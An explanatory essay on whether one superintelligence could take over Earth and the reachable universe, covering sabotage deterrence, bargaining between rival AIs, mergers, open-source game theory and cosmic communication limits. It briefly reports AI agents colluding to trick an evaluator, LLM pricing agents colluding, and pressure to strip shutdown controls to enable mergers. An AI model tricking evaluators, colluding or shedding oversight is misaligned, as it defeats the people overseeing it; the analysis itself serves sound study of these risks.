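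A rival could also sabotage the leading project before it is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that any state's bid for dominance would provoke such sabotage. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the project's training runs, then attack its power stations and data centres, if necessary with missiles. Data centres are vulnerable because they are large, fragile and easy to see from space. Since every leading state can do this to the others, they argue, none can expect to reach superintelligence alone and unopposed.

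The threat is believable because the attacker doesn't have to be sure. If a government thinks a foreign project has a 10% chance of leading to permanent domination, and sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing that, an attack reduces the risk by five percentage points. The attack is worth making if the likely retaliation is less than a twentieth as bad as being dominated. The same reasoning makes the standoff dangerous, since a government could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

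Sabotage has to come at the right time, too. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and satellites can't photograph a change in software. An attack may also only delay the project. If a saboteur who is four months behind sets the leader back six months, the saboteur is now two months ahead and becomes the next target. Repeated sabotage could keep everyone level for years, or push them towards a treaty.

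Deterrence by sabotage works best against a slow, visible takeoff, which is also the kind least likely to give anyone a decisive lead. If the last stage takes three years, other governments have time to discover it, make threats and act. But a three-week final stage, run on computers the company was already using for something else, might finish before those governments agreed on what was happening. To prevent that, they would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, against projects that still looked like ordinary business.

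## Would several superintelligences stay separate?

If nobody gains a decisive lead, perhaps because rivals keep sabotaging whoever is in front, several superintelligences could end up within reach of one another. They might fight until one is left, settle into a lasting balance, or join together. Either the fight or a complete merger would produce a singleton, so starting with several superintelligences doesn't guarantee that they will stay separate.

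On the Extropians list, the main issue was trust. In March 2000 sayke, the member who hoped to escape to Alpha Centauri, asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peacekeeping mind himself. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't trust you. I can't see your source code," and added that he almost certainly wouldn't trust the code even if he could see it. Den Otter still preferred to make deals with other uploads.

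Yudkowsky answered that such deals would hold only if the parties could punish cheats by striking back, or if they had what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. A superrational player cooperates because he expects anyone who reasons as he does to reach the same decision. Yudkowsky thought this was "nonthinkable", and that whether counterstrikes would work depended on physics. His figure of a 0.1% chance among rivals assumed that they would fight, though it isn't obvious why very intelligent beings would.

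### What a war would waste

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about states. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning and share what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose two superintelligences are disputing 100 star systems, and a war would ruin 20 of them. If they are evenly matched, each can expect to get 40 of the remaining 80 by fighting. Any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is therefore better for both than war. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 72 systems and its rival expects 8, so the possible bargains run from 72–28 to 92–8. However unequal the two sides are, the range of possible bargains is 20 systems wide, the same number that war would ruin.

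This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that both know the odds. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52 systems from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them that many. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can put much trust in what the other says.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. A superintelligence that had discovered a flaw in its rival's defences would have the same difficulty, since the rival would repair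 the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

Two sides that know everything about each other may still be unable to keep a promise. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Long acquaintance doesn't help them as it helped More's cooperative neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 56 systems to either side, so again no division satisfies both. In this example, peace is stable only if a surprise attack succeeds at most 62.5% of the time.

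Rapid change makes promises even harder to keep. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, but one will make a discovery next month that raises its chance of winning to 99%. The other can expect 40 systems if it fights now. If it waits, it can be sure of only 0.8, because the stronger side will have no reason to honour a more generous agreement. Fearon explains preventive wars this way, and points out that the side losing ground may start a war just because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. The rising side could avoid the war by giving away some of its new strength, perhaps by sharing the discovery or handing over computers.

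The final obstacle is a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because people can alternate, pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that bargains exist even when the prize is indivisible, and that the problem is commitment, because whoever loses the draw could still fight instead of accepting the result.

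This gives some support to both den Otter and Yudkowsky. Den Otter's balance of mature Powers is plausible because minds near the limits of technology would seldom overtake one another. But Yudkowsky had good reason to worry about the takeoff, when power shifts fastest and promises are least reliable.

### Building one successor

Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 list, that AIs could merge instead of relying on promises. Dai compared two AIs to two companies. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts. They can avoid this by merging, but then they have to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners.

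AIs might avoid both problems by jointly building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their aims, then giving it everything they own. Each would need to check the new AI only while they were building it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton without anyone having won a race or a war.

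The idea of averaging aims has a basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, published in 1955 in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It concerns a group choosing between risky options, and it has three conditions:

- Each member is consistent, in the sense that one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the member always prefers the option with the highest expected utility.
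- The group is consistent in the same sense and uses the same probabilities as its members.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Mongin (1994) writes this as

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + ... + *b*.

Harsanyi used the result to defend utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the standard objection that utility numbers may not measure well-being at all. The objection matters less for a merger, because the parties only have to accept the deal, not show that the total is morally important.

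They do have to agree on the weights. Suppose one mind, the forester, wants forests and another, the astronomer, wants telescopes, and they own fifty wet worlds and fifty dry ones. A forest is worth 3 points to the forester on a wet world and 1 on a dry world. Telescopes are worth 3 points to the astronomer on a dry world and 1 on a wet world. If they divide each kind of world equally, each gets 100 points. A merged mind that weighted them equally would put forests on all the wet worlds and telescopes on all the dry ones, giving each 150. But if the forester's weight were more than three times the astronomer's, the merged mind would put forests on every world, and the astronomer would get nothing.

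Two months after his first message, Dai found cases where no weights would work. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values a smaller share. A merged mind would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. They could instead agree to toss a coin and build a mind that wants only what the winner wants. But this works only if the loser cannot back out after the toss, which is Powell's problem again.

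Differing beliefs could also keep AIs from merging. In Dai's other example, two AIs are each 90% sure of a different combination for a safe, and each thinks its own guess is worth trying. A merged mind that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, too low to justify trying either, and would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would expect this and refuse to merge. But at least one of them must be badly wrong, and Harsanyi held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Minds that shared all their evidence might disagree much less, unless they had started from different assumptions, as Dai's AIs do.

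Negotiating over weights also rewards threats. If one of two evenly matched minds builds weapons that raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it can refuse any offer below 48 star systems, whereas before it would have accepted anything above 40. Both minds therefore have a reason to build weapons before they merge, even if neither expects to use them.

### Reading the other side's code

Yudkowsky's complaint about hidden source code raises the question of what openness would achieve. Game theorists often study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is like a single year of the game that More's neighbours played. The points are the same, and a player who cooperates with a cheat gets nothing. Someone who plays only once does better by cheating, whatever the other player does.

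This changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz devised in 2004. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and cheats everyone else. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching, and the pair is a "program equilibrium". This is close to the superrationality that Yudkowsky dismissed.

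CliqueBot will cheat a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cheats unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two DupocBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate if they search for long enough. The reasoning uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
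2. If there is a short enough proof of C, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes C true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C.
4. So there is a proof of C. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs are much harder to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received their opponents' code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to entrants that ignored it and played at random.

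Language models can now do better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. An error rate of 12% would be alarming if each mistake could be fatal, and a hostile superintelligence would presumably hide its intentions much better than these programs, which came from a public research library.

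It might also display one program and run another, or keep a copy of itself on a computer that nobody else knew about. Dai's joint construction addresses the problem of false code, since both parties can watch the new mind being built. But each still has to make sure that the other has handed over everything it owns. Today's AIs pose another problem because their code is short and reveals little about their behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. If one side could interpret the other's numbers, it might find a weakness to attack.

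### Armies of one person

Copies of the same mind start with the same aims, so they have less reason to inspect one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that groups of uploads copied from one person would outcompete individuals if the copies were willing to die for the group. He called such groups superorganisms.

A superorganism could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Uploads that wanted to survive would object to both practices. If competition had driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these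 uploads for computers.

Willingness to die also affects war. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals would see this as a disaster. To a superorganism, the deaths would be like the deletions that happen every day, and it could replace the dead as it rebuilt its hardware. In Fearon's terms, such a power loses less by going to war, so there are fewer bargains it would prefer to fighting.

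But superorganisms might also make peace more easily. If a thousand individuals combine into ten groups, the number of pairs that have to trust each other falls from 499,500 to 45. Shulman proposed that rival groups enforce treaties with joint inspection teams made up of copies from every side. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and the groups would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so they couldn't carry secrets home. Dai had wondered who could act as the trusted third party once only two groups were left. Shulman answered that a team drawn from both could do it. He thought that expanding such arrangements could create a singleton.

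In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that keeping copies' values the same would make them worse at their work. Copies doing different jobs need to adapt to those jobs, and their values may change as they adapt. Constantly replacing them with fresh copies of one original prevents this, but the fresh copies will be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought that uploads could get most of the same benefits from contracts. For example, someone could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that teams of copies might be larger than today's teams, but saw no reason for them to grow until they covered the world.

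His point about scale is persuasive for uploads, whose values are mixed up with everything else in their brains. It would be weaker for a mind designed to keep its aims fixed while it learned, though nobody yet knows how to build one. Today's AI agents sometimes behave a little like Shulman's copies. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In these incidents, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

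### Cooperation and collusion among today's agents

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six language models in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. All the models consistently chose selfishly when they played a game once with no extra arrangements. The researchers then tried four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' records, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments attached.

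Contracts and mediators worked best. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, cooperation increased. This is encouraging for companies that want their agents to work together. But someone outside the game enforced the contracts and made sure the mediator did what it had announced, and rival superintelligences would lack that help.

Agents can also cooperate without a contract, at other people's expense. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. The agents saw their own sales and profits but didn't know how customers would respond to a price. Patient agents, which the researchers told to care about long-term profit, learned to keep prices high:

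| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or information weakened the collusion, as did adding a fourth or fifth seller. A difference in size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found something similar when companies run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The leading companies cut production, and prices rose to 12–32% above the competitive level.

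The agents seem to avoid cutting prices partly because of worries about a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted such worries into agents' written reasoning. When they reran the market from that point, prices were significantly higher.

The pricing experiments don't show that superintelligences would find peace as easily. A seller who loses customers to a price cut can retaliate the next day, so these markets are much closer to More's neighbours than to Fearon's gunslingers. None of the agents could destroy a competitor, hide a weapon or double its abilities in a week. But the experiments do weaken the assumption that separate AIs will keep one another honest, since a few similar agents colluded without anyone telling them to.

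### Who is left out

A bargain between superintelligences would divide things according to what each could expect to win in a fight. In the star-system example, a party with a 0.1% chance of winning expects 0.08 of a system from war, so it can't credibly refuse an offer of 0.1. Humans might be in that position or a worse one.

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people. The builders of such an AI could choose to give weight to everyone’s interests. In a merger between superintelligences, however, the negotiators choose the weights, and they have no selfish reason to give any to a party that can neither help nor harm them.

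Glass's game shows how heavily cooperation depends on each player having some power. Nine written strategies took turns dividing money with one another, and a language model decided what each would do after reading the other. The player in charge could share equally or take everything. Strategies that shared with other sharers did best, and the one that always took everything came last. A strategy gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing, so it benefited from looking trustworthy to whoever would be in charge later. But every player got a turn in charge, and humans living among superintelligences might never get one. Nobody would then lose anything by taking from them.

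Hanson hoped that people could rely on the laws that robots used among themselves. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. He also saw a problem for safety research, because an AI that lets people switch it off or change its aims can't easily merge with one that doesn't. The other AI would be handing power to those people. If merging is a large advantage, there will be pressure to remove these controls.

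People could try to make a deal with AIs before AIs become much stronger than humans. But humans would then be in the position of Fearon's declining power, and they would have little reason to trust an AI's promise to leave them a share later unless the AI stood to lose by breaking it.

People wouldn't need a place in the negotiations if one of the superintelligences cared about them. The Earth is such a tiny part of the Solar System that even a superintelligence with a small share could spare the resources to protect it, as long as none of the others wanted it badly enough to fight for it. Somebody would still have to build a mind that cared about people, but it wouldn't have to be the first superintelligence or the strongest.

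## What it would take for one system to take over everywhere

If superintelligences on Earth merged, or fought until one was left, a single system would control the planet. "Taking over everywhere" could mean that or something much larger:

- One system ends up controlling the Earth.
- One system ends up controlling every place that life from Earth reaches.
- Every civilisation in the universe ends up under a single controller.

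Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is close to the claim that one system will take over every place that life from Earth reaches, since independent colonies within reach would rule out a singleton. The hypothesis doesn't cover life that began elsewhere, and it allows for other singletons too far away to interfere.

The claim about every civilisation could mean that each gets its own controller or that they all share one. A shared controller could not govern places that no signal can link. At most, separate controllers in those places could have arrived at the same values independently.

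Members of the Extropians list discussed something like this in September 1996. Clemmensen suggested that each star system might have one superintelligence that stayed at home. It would think so fast that anything it gained by sending a probe to another star would come too late to justify losing the computing it could do with the probe's mass. Hanson answered that we should expect a variety of motives across the visible universe unless some process pushed minds towards conformity. Leitl added that a self-copying probe would be too small for its loss to matter to the star system that sent it. A single civilisation that liked to travel would be enough to break Clemmensen's pattern. There is little evidence about how all civilisations end, because we have only one to study.

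### Six conditions

For one system to control every place that life from Earth reaches, roughly six things have to be true:

- One system gains a decisive lead, or several merge into one.
- It wants to control everything, or at least to stop anyone else from controlling any of it.
- It prevents or catches every group that tries to escape.
- Its aims stay stable.
- Its distant copies stay loyal.
- It meets no rival that it can't overrule.

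If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Nobody has measured these chances, and the result is very sensitive to them. It falls to about 12% if each chance is 70% and rises to about 53% if each is 90%.

The conditions aren't independent either. A mind that can keep its own aims stable can probably make loyal copies too. If those two conditions always occurred together, the combined probability would rise to 33%, and if all six did, it would be 80%. There are also other routes to the same result, such as a federation founded by treaty, which needs neither a decisive lead nor a merger. If that raised the first chance from 80% to 95%, the combined probability would be 31%. The 26% is therefore an illustration of how several likely steps can make an unlikely outcome, not a forecast.

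### Orders that take years to arrive

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light years away. Suppose rebels there double their strength every year. News of the revolt takes 4.37 years to reach the Solar System, and a reply sent at the speed of light takes another 4.37 years. By then the rebels are about 430 times as strong as when they started (2^8.74). A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would arrive about 13 years after the revolt began, when the rebels are about 8,800 times as strong.

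A controller therefore has to keep a copy of itself at every star, with enough power to act without asking permission. If a copy responds within a day, the rebels will have grown by only 0.2%.

Error correction can keep the copies' stored aims identical, but the copies will still meet different problems. If a copy isn't sure how its aims apply to something new, it can't consult the others without waiting years, so it has to decide alone, and different copies may decide differently. The controller could forbid its copies to learn, but that would make them easier for a clever rebel to outwit.

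Lee Corbin, another member of the list, had imagined a "Wind from Earth", in which technology elsewhere never catches up with Earth's and distant minds keep receiving advanced programs from home without knowing how subversive those programs are. A loyal copy would install whatever the centre sent. This would keep the colonies consistent but also spread any fault at the centre to all of them.

Leitl, replying to Corbin in May 2002, predicted a less orderly outcome, in which colonising beings would arrive in waves, as plants and animals do after a volcanic eruption. He thought control of the hardware was too important for anyone to give away. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had told sayke that nobody could outrun a superintelligence.

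Yudkowsky was right that a superintelligence could catch people fleeing in slow ships. If a crew leaves for Alpha Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light and a superintelligence follows twenty years later at 99% of the speed of light, it catches them about halfway there. But if the fugitives also have a superintelligence, both sides may have ships that travel close to the speed of light. At equal speeds, a pursuer who leaves a year later arrives a year later. The fugitives can then stay free if they can hide, or if a year is long enough to build defences.

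### Six hours of sunlight

A controller could avoid these chases by settling every destination first. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, including intelligence and self-reproduction, and to automate any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns, so they thought a 30-gram machine might be able to start a colony.

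The power would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. The first square kilometre of solar panels would power the mining, the mined material would become more collectors, and so on. If each batch took five years to process and put in place, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in about 31 years. Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, which would need rockets only for slowing down at the other end:

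| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the machine that starts the colony had to weigh 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

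Armstrong and Sandberg regard their figures for rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest part of the plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. By their estimate, about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journeys, so they allowed for 40 probes per galaxy. But a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially as dust increases. With ten times as much dust, only one in 31¹⁰ would survive, and each of the furthest galaxies would need around 700 trillion probes.

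If launches required few resources, the controller could reach every star in two or three rounds of copying. This would help it in one respect, because its aims would have few opportunities to change on the way.

Any small group with access to the swarm's power could also try to leave, because a launch would use so little of it. Launching one of the 35-tonne probes would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half, but the finished swarm would collect that much in eight millionths of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that criminals or oppressed people might try to escape this way, and that a dominant group could stop them by covering most of the reachable universe with "police probes". A controller that cannot watch everyone at home closely enough therefore has a reason to go everywhere, even if it would rather stay at home and has no other use for those galaxies.

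### Regions that lose touch

The controller could never reach most of the galaxies we can see, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away, measured by their present distance. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those now visible. (His figure is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because they assumed fewer galaxies in a given volume, and partly because their probes coast and lose speed.)

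About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but waiting ten million years would lose only 0.2% of those reachable now. A controller with no rivals could therefore spend a very long time checking its plans.

The moving edge gives fugitives a refuge. If they leave at almost the speed of light a year before the police do, they can reach about three galaxies that the police never will. The journey would take more than 400 billion years.

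Communication breaks down much closer to home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the greatest distance that light leaving now can cover as a budget, *R*max. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses up another *R*. The furthest colony that can exchange *n* messages with home, starting with its own first report, is therefore at the distance where

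*R*/*v* + *nR* = *R*max.

The share of all colonised space within that distance is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. Setting *n* to one gives the share that can report home, and setting it to two gives the share that can also receive an answer:

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Colonies that can never report home | Colonies that can report and get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 6% |
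| 99% | 87% | 4% |

Colonies too far away for their reports to reach the centre could still receive its orders for billions of years, but the centre would never find out whether they obeyed.

Galaxies that are closer together can stay in contact for longer. Olson puts the limit for the nearest large galaxy outside our own group at about 2,770 messages. But Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will have permanently lost contact.

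Suppose a copy of the controller survives in each group, and all the copies still have the same aims. On Bostrom's account, they could be called separate singletons, because they are out of contact, or one agency, because they share values. It makes more sense to call them separate, because although they can carry out a plan made before they parted, they can't make joint decisions about anything that comes up afterwards or help each other put down a revolt.

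Isolation also makes perfect uniformity unlikely. If 20 billion galaxies were divided into groups the size of our own, which has 55, there would be about 360 million isolated regions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the original aims, about 360 would lose them, and no other region could correct them. But their neighbours would be safe from them, and Ord thinks this safety might give each region much more liberty in how it runs itself.

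These limits depend on whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says the evidence supports a constant density but hasn't settled the question. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no final limit on travel, and communication between distant regions could remain possible. An expanding civilisation would then eventually meet others, provided that the chance of intelligent life arising on any given planet isn't zero.

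### Civilisations that started elsewhere

The system might meet others much sooner. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. It models alien civilisations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another such civilisation displaces them.

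Hanson and colleagues assume that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps. The chance of completing *n* such steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as the Earth would have a million times the chance. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. They explain our early arrival by proposing a deadline, since expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no empty places where later ones could arise.

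They also have an explanation for why we can't see any of these civilisations. A civilisation that expands at more than about half the speed of light arrives not long after its light does. It would already have arrived at most of the places its light has reached, and prevented people from evolving there to see it.

By their estimate, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is only about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord thinks are within reach of Earth.

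This is a long chain of reasoning from very little data, and it assumes that the present is a typical date for an expanding civilisation to begin. The puzzle it solves also largely disappears if life requires only one or two unlikely steps and long-lived stars don't suit life. But if the model is even roughly right, a controller from Earth would eventually have neighbours. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. If two equals shared a border, neither would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though Earth's controller might have been one for a billion years.

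An older civilisation could also have got here first. Its probes may already be here, programmed to stay hidden and stop rivals from spreading, in which case the controller of our part of the universe would not have come from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this only as one possible explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations.

### Attack and defence between the stars

A border would last only if defence were strong enough, and near the Earth it may not be. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons and in moving and tracking spacecraft favour attackers there.

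Distance makes a moving target harder to hit. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours examines a laser attack from the Andromeda galaxy. The defenders get no warning, because the first light to reach them is the beam itself. But the attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere. If it had moved at just one metre per second in an unknown direction, it could be a thousand times as far from its predicted position as the Earth is from the Sun. Moving offers less protection between neighbouring stars. Seeing and hitting a target at Alpha Centauri would take nine years, and at the same speed the habitat would have moved less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

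Capturing a place is harder than hitting it, because the attackers have to stop when they get there. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invasion ships must carry fuel for slowing down and spend energy accelerating that fuel. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a 30-gram machine arriving at half the speed of light needs a fission rocket about a million times as heavy to stop. Defenders can put the same resources into weapons instead.

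An attacker who only wants to destroy a target doesn't have to slow down on arrival. A one-kilogram lump of metal moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as three million tonnes of TNT. Planets can't dodge it, and a swarm of mirrors can't move far from its star without losing the light it was built to collect. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that the sky may look empty because conspicuous species tend to die out, which would require attacks to succeed across interstellar distances quite often. Hanson and colleagues mention an even more extreme weapon. If empty space is unstable, someone might be able to trigger a collapse that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

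*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that space warfare probably mostly favors defenders, though its author isn't a physicist and warns of possible mistakes. The argument is fairly convincing for conquest, as opposed to destruction. An attacker who can destroy a star system but not capture it might still rule by threats, unless the defenders could destroy something in return.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. An early takeover would then be very hard to undo, but a late one would be very difficult to achieve, so a controller would need to be in place before the first independent ship left. If those who left could build as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg's machines, a head start of about thirty years would give them the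 full power of a star before anyone arrived to stop them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg suggested that people might want to work out what rules should hold for all their descendants while humans still live on Earth or just above it. Those descendants will eventually be too scattered to coordinate. A single controller could impose such rules, but a group of powers could also agree on them and build them into every ship before it left.
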